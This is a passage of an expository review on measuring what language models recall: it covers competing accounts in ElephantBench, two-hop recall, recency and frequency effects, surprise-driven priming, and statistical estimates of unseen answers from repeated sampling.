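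One reason may be that a famous name is not necessarily a strong competitor. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) distinguishes wrong answers that are popular in general from wrong answers that often appear alongside the subject of the question. Asked who directed a film, a model might name a better-known director or someone who often appears in articles about that film. Of the study's three popularity measures, how often the subject and the right answer appear together tracked accuracy most closely. A very famous scientist with no particular link to the question may be easy to reject. The two-candidate format also shows the model both names, which makes the task closer to recognition than to recall, and competition may matter less in recognition.

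### How ElephantBench tests for a second account

Real training data often contains two incompatible answers to one question. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can give both. Its benchmark, ElephantBench, has 1,094 questions on which published sources disagree. For example, some sources give Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August.

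To find such disagreements, Pan and colleagues ran a large collection of web pages through the kind of filter developers use to choose high-quality training text, and kept the pages it rejected. A language model labelled each page by topic, and the researchers paired pages that shared a topic or mentioned the same person, place or event. The topic labels alone removed at least 93.4% of the possible pairs. The same model then compared the full text of the pages in each remaining pair and classified them as agreeing about a fact, contradicting each other or dealing with different things.

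OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 8,254 questions from a sample of 4,127 contradictions. Half of the questions named the subject and half described it through clues. Another model searched the web for independent, authoritative support for each answer, and three of the researchers reviewed the remaining questions. The 1,094 that survived come from only 402 underlying disagreements, so the benchmark covers fewer separate cases than it has questions.

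ElephantBench is a better test of competing accounts than of obscure facts. Pan and colleagues' description of the material as long-tail knowledge is only partly right, because the filter rejects pages for poor quality, and a poor page can be about a famous person. Besides Mother Teresa, the benchmark includes questions about the death of Marilyn Monroe and the birth of Frederick Douglass. Often one of the two accounts is rare, while the fact itself is well known.

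An answer counts as complete recall if it contains both accounts, partial recall if it contains one, and failed recall if it contains neither or endorses a wrong answer. Pan and colleagues also report conditional completeness, the share of complete answers among those that are complete or partial. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the answers and agreed with human graders on 90% to 93% of them. It was also one of the 32 models tested but finished fifth, so there is no obvious sign that it favoured its own answers.

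| Model | Complete | Partial | Failed | Conditional completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% | 53.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.0% | 52.2% | 2.8% | 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 5.4% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 32.3% | 59.2% | 8.5% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 19.5% | 55.5% | 25.1% | 26.0% |
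| Qwen3.5 2B | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% | 8.8% |

Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, did best. A conventional test that accepted either account would have given it 97.6% and would not have shown that it left out the other account on 45% of the questions.

The results for Qwen3.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, fit poorly with the claim by Zhang and colleagues that larger models overshadow rare facts more. From the smallest Qwen model to the largest, complete recall rose from 1.7% to 32.3%. Partial recall rose too, but mostly because the larger models could recall something on questions where the smallest recalled nothing. Conditional completeness, which accounts for this, quadrupled. The two studies measure different things, since a question in ElephantBench allows both answers, while a question about an event in Istanbul has one right answer that the model must not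 confuse with Dubai. But for real facts, Smith and colleagues also found that recall improved with model size, so it seems unwise to expect rare facts to become harder to recall as models grow.

### What a missing account means

Partial recall may result from a model following its instructions rather than from a failure of memory. Pan and colleagues told the models to state all the values they recalled if they recalled that "different reputable sources" disagreed, to give one value if they knew only one, and to use no more than three sentences. The questions didn't mention any disagreement. These instructions don't require every account a model has come across, so a model that remembers the second account as a mistake can follow them perfectly by leaving it out.

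At least one printed answer looks like a case of this. Asked when Marilyn Monroe died, a small Qwen model without reasoning gave 5 August 1962 and added that some biographies suggest 4 August. In reasoning mode, it gave only 5 August and stated that no reputable source gives a different date. The same weights produced both answers, so the model had some access to the second date. Pan and colleagues count the change as a loss of recall, but it may instead reflect a stricter threshold for what to mention.

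The pattern across types of disagreement also fits this explanation. Averaged over all the models, complete recall was 38.9% where sources differed because they measured or estimated something differently, but only 18.0% where they reported different things. Thirty of the 32 models gave both 50 million and 100 million for the death toll of the 1918 influenza pandemic, which are credible competing estimates. None gave both figures for a vote in New Zealand's parliament, which one source put at 78 in favour and another at 80. Pan and colleagues describe this case as a corrected tally, and few people would repeat a superseded figure. But superseded figures also appear in fewer documents, so a model may never have stored them.

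Partial recall therefore mixes facts the model hasn't stored, facts it has stored but can't produce, and facts it could produce but leaves out as wrong. The benchmark can't measure how large each group is. A follow-up question asking for any other reported values, including doubtful ones, would help separate the last group from the others. Without that follow-up, the 45% for Kimi K3 is best read as an upper limit on how often its memory was incomplete.

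### Exposure to each account

Pan and colleagues counted how many pages in their collection supported each account, excluding the pages used to build the question. They took logarithms of the two counts, standardized them and fitted a linear regression. Each row below gives the change in percentage points associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure for one account, with exposure for the other held fixed.

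| One standard deviation more exposure for | Complete | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The more common account | −4.0 | +14.2 | −10.2 |
| The rarer account | +15.1 | −15.4 | +0.3 |

When the common account has more exposure, models fail less often, but most of the additional answers contain only one account. When the rarer account has more exposure, the failure rate is almost the same, but more answers contain both accounts instead of one. This suggests that a model's ability to answer at all depends on exposure to the common account, and that exposure to the rarer account affects whether the model includes it.

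Complete recall falls slightly as the rival account becomes more common (−4.0 in the top row). This is consistent with competition between the accounts, but also with models treating an account as less reputable when nearly every source contradicts it. The effect is small next to the 15.1 points for the rarer account's own exposure. If the same holds elsewhere, whether a test misses a fact probably depends more on how rarely the fact appears than on how common its rivals are.

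These are correlations, and the page counts come from a public collection rather than from any tested model's training data. Pan and colleagues give no margins of error for the coefficients.

### Reasoning and pooling on ElephantBench

Reasoning mode raised complete recall by 14.0 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 12.9 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model. Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters gained only 0.7 to 4.4 points, and the two smallest Qwen3.5 models lost 0.6 and 0.4 points. Pan and colleagues suggest that deliberation can suppress the less prominent account in small models, but on 1,094 questions those losses are net changes of about seven and four questions, too few to support any conclusion. The Monroe answer is an example of suppression, but it doesn't show that suppression is common.

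Pooling the models helped more. Choosing the best answer to each question from all 32 models raises complete recall to 81.2% and leaves no failures. This is a best case, because choosing the best answer requires the answer key. On the other 206 questions, no single answer contained both accounts. One model may have given the first account and another the second, but this measure doesn't count such combinations. The result shows that different models leave out different things, so a second model can suggest questions to a tester that the first one's answers would not have suggested. It doesn't show that Kimi K3 has stored the accounts that other models supplied.

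### Two-hop recall

Half of the questions in ElephantBench identify their subject indirectly. For example, a model may be asked for the birth date of the Albanian-born nun who founded the Missionaries of Charity and won the 1979 Nobel Peace Prize, so it has to identify Mother Teresa and then recall the date. Eight leading models did almost as well on these questions as on those that name their subject, with a mean difference of 0.65 points that was not statistically significant. However, most models in the benchmark had reasoning switched on, so they could write down the subject's name before trying to recall the answer.

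A two-hop question requires a model to recall two stored facts in sequence. To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?", the model must connect the song to Lennon and then Lennon to Ono, which makes Lennon the bridge between the two facts. A model that reasons in writing can name Lennon first and then recall his wife, but one that must answer immediately has to do both steps internally.

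Testing indirect links with real facts is difficult because a model can give the right answer without combining the facts. "Imagine" and Yoko Ono appear together in many documents, so a model might link them directly. Even tests of single facts have a similar problem. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined 1,209 statements that researchers had widely used to study how models recall facts, all of which an older model had completed correctly. They judged that 510 of the completions probably relied on surface cues such as a person's name.

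Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided the problem by inventing 693 chains of facts in which one character is married to another, who was born in some city. For instance, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on both facts of every chain, with each fact phrased in 30 ways and the two facts always in separate documents. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, so that models could learn how to join facts. They tested the models on the remaining 243 chains.

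All four models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly, and they did well on the two-hop questions when they could reason in writing. Without written reasoning, their accuracy was no better than chance, and the two open models gave the right city about the same probability as a city taken at random from the other answers. A tester who asked only where Russ's spouse was born, and allowed no written reasoning, would have found no evidence that the models could recall the two facts behind the answer.

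Balesni and colleagues tried to fix this. A model processes text through its layers in order, so it can use Hay to look up Showing only if it found Hay in an earlier layer. If facts were stored in random layers, about half of the chains would be in a workable order by chance, which suggests that order isn't the whole problem. Forcing the first fact into early layers and the second into later ones didn't help, and neither did training one layer to represent the bridge, Hay.

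A Llama model with 8 billion parameters did answer some two-hop questions without written reasoning when both facts of a chain appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. Balesni and colleagues suggest that the shared document lets a model learn to predict Showing from Russ directly. If so, the model is recalling one direct link rather than making two hops. A model would then recall a link much more easily if people had already written the two facts down together than if nobody had made the link.

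The same Llama model could also join an invented fact to a real one. It learned, for example, that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and then had to answer questions about Scala's creator or release year without any mention of Scala. It recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. If it had always joined the facts it recalled, it would have scored around 65%, so it joined them less than a third of the time. No shortcut could explain the correct answers, because no document links an invented person to Scala's creator.

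It is unclear why one real fact makes such a difference. Balesni and colleagues think the earlier failure probably occurs because a model learns Hay as an output in one fact and as an input in the other, and the two internal forms don't match. They were surprised that models can join the facts when one is real. The total failure on invented chains may be partly due to fine-tuning, so it may not apply to everything a model learns in its original training. On two-hop questions about real people and things, leading models at the time also had a gap between immediate answers and answers reached by writing out the steps, though the gap may have been narrowing as models grew. Balesni and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Lindsey and others that found both genuine two-hop processing and shortcuts inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

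### Inference from scattered training evidence

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether a model can infer a fact that no single training document states by combining clues from many documents. In one of its five tasks, the researchers labelled Paris "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of how far City 50337 is from other cities, such as 16,900 km from Sydney. One distance places the city somewhere on a circle around Sydney, and a few such circles meet at a single point. No statement named Paris or France, and the researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away so that the model couldn't guess the location from a nearby city.

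The researchers did this for five cities at once, with 5,045 training examples for each, and repeated the experiment ten times. Without writing out any reasoning, the models could then correctly answer questions about which city City 50337 was, what country it was in, and what people eat there more often than a baseline with shuffled labels. In other tasks, models learned how biased a coin was from individual flips, or the definition of a function from examples of its inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to compare them. But performance was unreliable, and models failed to learn some functions.

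This seems to conflict with the models' failure to get from Russ to Showing, but the two kinds of connection are probably made at different times. During fine-tuning, a model that comes to treat City 50337 as Paris will predict thousands of distances better, so training rewards it for making the connection. Training on the separate facts about Russ and Hay gives no such reward for joining them in advance. There is some support for this explanation: when the researchers put up to 200 of the distance statements in the prompt instead of the training data, GPT-3.5 failed on the city task, which suggests that it doesn't solve the puzzle when it answers. Once training has linked City 50337 to Paris, naming its country requires combining one new link with one old one, which sometimes worked for the invented programmers.

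Test designers can easily overlook facts of this kind. No document states them, so their exposure is zero by definition, and a question writer who works from the documents won't find them. The passage test that Calderon and colleagues use doesn't apply either, because there is no original passage.

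## Whether recall favours recent or vivid material

People tend to recall recent and striking events more easily than others. Language models might do the same, but the evidence is much weaker than the evidence that frequency affects recall. Researchers have tested frequency by changing how often facts appear in training data and measuring the effect on models' answers. Most studies of recency and vividness measure something other than recall, and some claims rest only on an analogy with people.

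Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024), in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, draw this kind of analogy with human psychology. They attribute an availability heuristic to models, but define it as drawing heavily on information repeated often in the training data, which is the same as the effect of exposure. They also attribute a recency effect to models, which they connect to training on people's ratings of answers. Their main example is that GPT-4 did worse on some tasks in June 2023 than in March, and they present the connection as speculation. They don't compare a model's recall of recent and older facts.

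A fact can be recent for a model because it came late in training, because it concerns a recent date, or because it is in the prompt. These don't always coincide, since a model may process a page from 2012 at the end of training and one from 2023 near the start.

### Late in training

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured how quickly models forget. They took partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model, and continued training them with invented passages added to the data, including one about a government of Mars. Some passages appeared ten times, 100 training steps (updates to the weights) apart, and others appeared once. Throughout, the researchers measured the log probability $\ell$ that the model gave to the correct words in 1,800 test sentences.

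Each exposure raised this log probability sharply, and then the gain shrank. The share of the gain left $t$ steps after the peak is

$$R(t) = \frac{\ell(t) - \ell_{\text{before}}}{\ell_{\text{peak}} - \ell_{\text{before}}}, \qquad R(t_1) - R(t_2) \approx a \log\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

For an OLMo model with 7 billion parameters, partway through training, $a$ was 0.25 when the passage reappeared word for word and 0.21 when it reappeared in paraphrase. The logarithm must be to base 10, because the gains were still visible at the end of the experiment, and with a natural logarithm they would have vanished well before then. The model lost about a fifth to a quarter of the gain between 10 and 100 steps, and the same amount again between 100 and 1,000. A fact from the last few steps of training has a real advantage, but most facts appear so far from the end that moving them a little later would hardly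 matter.

Recency is also hard to separate from frequency. If a fact appears $n$ times at random points in training, the gap between its last appearance and the end of training is, on average, $1/(n+1)$ of the run. That is half the run for a fact that appears once and 1% for one that appears 99 times. Common facts are therefore almost always recent too, and the timing of exposure probably matters most for rare facts.

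Chang and colleagues suggest that some facts are too rare to learn at all. If a fact reappears only after the model has lost what it gained from the previous exposure, the gains never accumulate, however long training lasts. This would explain poor recall in the long tail, but the hypothesis extends the forgetting curve well beyond the 2,000 steps they observed. In WikiProfile, however, Gemini 3 Pro had encoded nearly all the rare facts. Those facts may still appear often enough to be learned, and training with larger batches, which Chang and colleagues found slows forgetting, would allow a model to learn rarer facts.

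Models may also retain a trace of when they learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on six successive sets of questions and answers about famous people. They replaced the names with made-up strings so that the model's earlier knowledge couldn't help. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). The probe distinguished people in the first set from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, including people it had not been trained on.

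When the researchers retrained the model on an earlier set, that set moved to the "most recent" end of the scale. But training on one set for 15 passes instead of five also moved it in that direction, so the trace reflects the amount of training as well as its timing. Even after 30 further passes through all six sets mixed together, when every set was equally recent, a new probe could still distinguish the first set from the last with about 63% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

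Such a trace doesn't make late facts easier to recall. With extra training, the model could identify which of two stages a name came from with 80% accuracy, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't claim that models use this information when answering ordinary questions. Neither group compared recall of equally frequent facts from early and late in training, which would be a direct test.

### Late in the calendar

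Many facts change, such as who leads a country, so training data contains both old and new answers. Several studies have found that models lean towards the older ones, which suggests that recall does not favour recent information.

In *Set the Clock* (2024), Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues wrote 20,148 questions that each had at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. Meta's Llama 2 was trained on data up to September 2022, but its answers best matched the facts as of 2019. They then fine-tuned the model on 2022 answers to 5,000 questions, chosen because it could already sometimes produce those answers. On separate questions that didn't mention a date, its score against the 2022 answers rose by up to 62%. Since the fine-tuning didn't include the answers to those questions, the model must already have stored many of them. Fine-tuning towards 2010 also raised its score for that year,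 to as much as 2.8 times the original.

Models probably lean towards older material partly because older versions of a fact appear in more documents. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured which versions each model predicted best. RedPajama, an open model, did best on versions from mid-2019, although its training data included a full copy of Wikipedia from 2023. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in that data came from earlier versions, mostly because web collections keep old copies of pages.

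The best evidence that the number of copies matters comes from the model Pythia. Its developers had included a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times in the training data, and the model predicted versions from that month best. In a version of Pythia trained without the duplicates, predictions no longer peaked sharply at that month, and the best match moved to an earlier date. Removing duplicates also changes other parts of the data, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The method also measures how well a model predicts an article's wording, which is only indirect evidence of the facts it would recall.

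The same lag appears in somewhat newer models. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Wikipedia test and compared it with a test of verb tense. The tense test gave models openings such as "In 1960 there" and found the first year for which a present or future verb was more likely than a past one.

| Model | Training data ends | Best-matching Wikipedia version | Year when tense changes |
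|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | September 2020 | March 2020 | 2019 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | December 2023 | November 2020 | 2022 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 |
| OLMo 2 1B | December 2023 | October 2018 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | September 2018 | 2024 |

For the four newer models, the best-matching Wikipedia version was three to five years older than the end of the training data, while the tense test was off by about a year at most. These models had clearly learned from late text, even though they predicted older articles better. The type of question also matters. Before any training to follow instructions, OLMo 2 7B averaged 2016 when asked directly for the current year, compared with 2024 on the tense test.

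In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) collected 8,746 cases in which one person had replaced another in a post, such as head of state or chief executive, and compared the probabilities that four open models gave to the two names. The earlier holder was more likely in 53–54% of cases. This very slight lean may come partly from changes that happened too late to be in a model's training data.

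Hossain and colleagues added a date to the question to find cases where a model had stored the newer name but favoured the older one. Of the cases where the dated question made the newer name likely enough to count as stored, 4% to 10% fitted this pattern, depending on the model. The rate was highest for heads of state, at 7% to 24%. A prompt with a date recovered the newer name in 61–81% of these conflicts, but this result is partly circular because the conflicts were chosen partly for their response to a date. The researchers suspect that older names have had more exposure, but they tested this only indirectly.

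Other evidence suggests that recall favours recent facts. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were only 25–54% as accurate on multiple-choice questions about superseded medical guidelines as on questions about current ones. But the questions about old guidelines required models to link a recommendation to a particular year, which is harder than recalling the recommendation alone. Badhe and colleagues argue more generally that training on modern web text weakens recall of history that people rarely discuss online.

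All these results could come from differences in how many training documents mention each fact. When developers collect training data, people have had less time to write about last year's appointment than about one from three years earlier, and they may have written very little online about an obscure event from 1850. Models would then do best on the period with the most documents, whether or not it was the latest. To show that dates have their own effect, researchers would need to compare facts from different years that appear in equally many documents, and none of these studies did.

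### In the prompt

*When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that adding outdated passages to yes-or-no questions often shifted models back towards older answers, even when they might have stored newer ones. This shows that a model may rely on text in the prompt, but not that recent facts are easier to recall from its weights.

Tests of cognitive bias have the same limitation. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases using pairs of prompts that were identical except for a trigger. In one pair, a marketing manager had to choose what share of a budget to spend on a promotion, and one prompt first asked whether the share should be above 87%. To test availability in this way, a researcher could ask for the probability of a flood in both prompts, describe a recent flood in only one, and compare the estimates.

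In its simplest form, Malberg and colleagues' score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one, so a change from 10% to 20% gets the same score as a change from 40% to 80%.

The flood test would measure how the model uses an example the tester has just supplied. The model wouldn't have to recall any floods, so the example could sway it even if recent floods were no easier for it to recall. A higher estimate might not be a mistake, since a recent flood can be evidence that an area is prone to flooding. To test availability in recall, researchers would have to keep the prompt the same and vary what the model saw in training, for example by making one group of people more famous than another and then asking which group was larger. This would be closer to Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with famous names.

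Some prompts in *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) touch on availability by explaining that events can be easier to recall because they are "vivid, recent, or emotionally striking". One version encourages the model to trust this feeling and another warns against it. Probes could tell such pairs of prompts apart with an average accuracy of 97.8% across four families of bias, but they may have detected differences in wording. In a separate test, triggers for judgment biases such as anchoring and sunk cost shifted three models' answers by an average of 2.7 to 7.7 points on a 100-point scale, but this test didn't measure availability.

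### Surprising text as a stand-in for vividness

For a person, a vivid event evokes strong images or emotions. Language models have no agreed equivalent, but one measurable candidate is surprise, meaning that the model gives a word low probability in its context. However, text can be surprising without being vivid, such as a string of scrambled words.

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, studied what happens after a model learns surprising text. They created 1,320 short texts, ranging from plain facts to scrambled words, each containing one of 12 keywords. One text claims that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. In a separate run for each text, they added it to 20–40 consecutive batches of training data. They then measured how much more likely the keyword had become after unrelated openings on the same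 theme, such as "The color of polluted water is". Their "priming" score is

$$S_{\text{prime}} = \text{average over openings } c \text{ of } \frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword} \mid c)}{p_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword} \mid c)}$$

After training on a text about joy that contained the keyword "vermilion", a model completed a sentence about polluted water by suggesting that the water could be vermilion. The lower a keyword's probability in the text before training, the more it spread into other answers afterwards. Keywords with an initial probability above about one in a thousand spread little. The pattern held in three families of models, and three exposures to the text were enough to produce it. The relationship was much weaker when the text was only in the prompt.

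Sun and colleagues also tested whether surprise causes the spread. They took the 48 texts with the most priming and added intermediate explanations that made the keyword less surprising. The typical priming score fell by 75% in Google's PaLM 2 and by 50% in a Gemma and a Llama model. This is fairly good evidence that surprise makes new material spread into unrelated answers.

The link between surprise and priming isn't evidence that surprising facts are easier to recall. Models trained on less surprising rewrites of the texts still memorised the originals, so they didn't need the surprise to learn them. In another experiment, discarding the largest 8% of the changes to PaLM 2's weights cut priming by 96% but left memorisation largely intact. Priming and memorisation rose together early in training in PaLM 2, but not in Llama or Gemma, so a high priming score is a poor guide to whether a model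 could answer a question about the fact itself.

Sun and colleagues compare their finding with the role of surprise in forming memories in mammals, but the comparison doesn't extend to recall. To test whether surprise affects recall, researchers could train a model on surprising and unsurprising facts with equal exposure, continue training it on other material, and then ask about both kinds of fact. The effect Sun and colleagues did find mainly causes wrong answers in an elicitation test. For example, a model that has learned that joy is vermilion may name that colour when asked about water.

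## What repeated sampling finds and what it leaves unseen

A model that has stored a rare fact may produce it in only a small share of its answers. The simplest remedy is to ask the same question many times, which turns up answers that a single attempt would miss. How often the answers repeat also gives the tester some idea of how many remain unseen.

### How many samples it takes

Suppose a model gives a particular answer with probability $p$ each time. It fails to give that answer once with probability $1-p$, and if the samples are independent, it fails $n$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. Researchers often report the complement, pass@k, which is the probability that at least one of $k$ samples is correct:

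$$P(\text{no hit in } n \text{ samples}) = (1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

| Probability of the answer | No hit in 8 samples | In 100 | In 1,000 | In 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43% | <0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 37% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 90% | 37% | <0.01% |
| 0.0001 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

An answer with a probability of 0.001 probably won't appear in 100 samples, and more than a third of the time it won't appear in 1,000. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing it needs about 3,000. Some stored answers may be so unlikely that they never appear in 1,000 samples.

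These figures depend on the sampling settings. Temperature divides every token's score before the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Halving the temperature squares the ratio between two tokens' probabilities, so an answer that was 900 times less likely than the most likely one becomes 810,000 times less likely. Nucleus sampling discards unlikely tokens, keeping only the most likely ones that together make up, for example, 90% of the probability. If it discards the first token of the right answer, $p$ is zero and no number of samples will produce that answer.

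A correct answer is also weaker evidence of knowledge when it takes many attempts to get. Suppose a model has learned only that Oasis came from Manchester, and picks at random from 40 Manchester clubs when asked where they first played. It will name the Boardwalk, the correct answer, 2.5% of the time, and has a 92% chance of naming it at least once in a hundred samples. The tester can allow for this by asking the same question about other Manchester bands that first played at different clubs. If the model names the Boardwalk much more often for Oasis than for the others, it has probably stored some link between Oasis and the club.

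### What a run without hits can rule out

If $n$ samples produce no hits, $p$ could still be above zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a run without hits would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A thousand samples without a hit are therefore compatible with a rate as high as 0.3%, which would produce 30,000 hits over ten million queries. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't distinguish these cases. The tester would need three million samples without a hit to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below one per million queries.

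Ruling out even a single hit is harder still. To be 95% confident that the chance of any hit in $N$ future queries is below 5%, a tester needs about $60N$ samples without a hit, so the tester must query the model far more than its users will.

The bound also applies only to whatever the tester sampled from. A thousand answers to one prompt put a bound on the rate for that prompt but reveal almost nothing about the rate for a different one. A tester who wants a bound on what users will see has to draw prompts at random from the ones users will send.

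### Counting the unseen from the repeats

Many tests look for a whole set of answers. Suppose a tester keeps asking a model to name one Manchester band, and the model's answers have these invented probabilities:

| Group of bands | Number in the group | Probability of each | Expected to appear in 1,000 answers | In 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 10 | 5% | 10 | 10 |
| Less famous | 100 | 0.4% | 98 | 100 |
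| Obscure | 1,000 | 0.01% | 95 | 632 |
| **All** | **1,110** | | **203** | **742** |

Each figure in the last two columns is the number of bands in the group multiplied by $1-(1-p)^n$. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) uses the same formula to model how an AI system discovers new results, with $p$ multiplied by the chance that the checker accepts a valid result. A grader that rejects half of the right answers therefore doubles the number of samples a tester needs.

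After 1,000 answers, the tester has seen 18% of the bands the model can name, but there is a 90% chance that the next answer will be one the tester has already seen. A tester who stopped when new names became infrequent would miss most of the bands.

A real tester doesn't know the probabilities, but can use how often each answer has appeared to estimate what is missing. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed the basic method while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. They estimated the probability that the next observation will be new as the share of observations that have appeared exactly once. Suppose 88 answers name 61 different bands: 40 once, 15 twice and 6 three times. The estimated probability that the next answer will be a new band is then 40/88, or 45%.

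Good and Toulmin later extended this to the number of new items in a second batch of the same size. Suppose a band appears $\lambda$ times on average in a batch. If its appearances follow a Poisson distribution, which is a good approximation for rare events, it is absent from the first batch and present in the second with probability

$$e^{-\lambda}(1-e^{-\lambda}) = e^{-\lambda}\lambda - e^{-\lambda}\frac{\lambda^2}{2!} + e^{-\lambda}\frac{\lambda^3}{3!} - \dots$$

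The terms on the right are the probabilities that the band appears exactly once, twice and three times in the first batch. If $n_s$ is the number of bands that appeared $s$ times, adding up these terms over all bands gives an estimate of $n_1 - n_2 + n_3 - \dots$ new bands. In the example, the estimate is 40 − 15 + 6 = 31.

In *Estimating the number of unseen species*, Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015) trace the problem to butterfly collecting. In the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on, and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Alternately adding and subtracting these counts (118 − 74 + 44 − ...) gives an estimate of 75.

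### How far the estimate can reach

For a second batch $t$ times as large as the first, the formula becomes $t n_1 - t^2 n_2 + t^3 n_3 - \dots$. This works well when $t$ is at most one, but at larger values the powers of $t$ grow too quickly for the estimate to be reliable. With $t = 10$, the Manchester example gives 400 − 1,500 + 6,000, or 4,900 new bands in only 880 further answers. If one fewer band had appeared three times, the estimate would have been 1,000 lower.

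Smoothing reduces the weight on the higher counts. Orlitsky and colleagues cut off the sum at a random point and average over the possible cut-offs, because the errors from neighbouring cut-offs tend to have opposite signs and cancel. One version, which Efron and Thisted had devised in 1976 by a different route, is

$$\hat U(t) = \sum_{s=1}^{k} -(-t)^s \; P\!\left(\text{Bin}\!\left(k, \tfrac{1}{t+1}\right) \ge s\right) n_s$$

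The probability in the middle is the chance of at least $s$ heads in $k$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $1/(t+1)$, where the tester chooses $k$.

Orlitsky and colleagues proved that smoothed estimates can be accurate up to a multiple of the original sample size $n$ that grows in proportion to $\log n$, and that no method can go substantially further for every possible distribution. To predict further, a tester has to assume something about the items that haven't appeared. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, follows earlier statisticians in assuming a power law, under which the number of distinct items grows as a fixed power of the sample size. He estimates the exponent as $n_1$ divided by the number of distinct items seen so far, which is 40/61 for the bands.

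The table applies each method to the same 61 bands.

| Further answers | Unsmoothed | Smoothed, $k=6$ | Smoothed, $k=10$ | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 (as many again) | 31 | 30 | 31 | 35 |
| 880 (10 times) | 4,900 | 102 | 235 | 233 |
| 8,800 (100 times) | 5.9 million | 131 | 415 | 1,197 |

The methods give nearly the same estimate for another 88 answers. For a hundred times as many, even the three plausible estimates differ by a factor of nine, and the original 88 answers don't show which one is right. A larger sample would make the estimates more stable, but a hundredfold extrapolation would still depend heavily on the choice of method.

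### KnowSum

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied the smoothed estimator to language models. Their method, KnowSum, has five steps:

1. Prompt the model many times for items of one kind, such as theorems.
2. Check each item against outside sources and discard those that don't match.
3. Group different names for the same item, such as "Pythagorean theorem" and "Theorem of Pythagoras".
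4. Count how many items appeared once, twice, three times and so on.
5. Use the smoothed estimator to predict how many new items would appear in a hundred times as many further queries, and add this to the number seen.

For theorems, they asked each model 30,000 times for a list of 20 names and checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical reference sites. For diseases, they asked 3,000 times for a list of 50 names and checked them against the Human Disease Ontology, a database of 11,872 diseases. They tested $k$ values of 6, 8 and 10 and chose whichever best predicted held-back answers.

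| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Share seen | Diseases seen | Estimated total | Share seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% | 1,777 | 7,564 | 23% |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 78% | 1,374 | 3,002 | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% | 589 | 1,096 | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 82% | 523 | 706 | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 753 | 1,194 | 63% | 859 | 1,276 | 67% |
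| Qwen2.5 7B | 444 | 1,162 | 38% | 763 | 763 | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 60% | 213 | 686 | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 61% | 193 | 752 | 26% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 19% | 298 | 306 | 97% |

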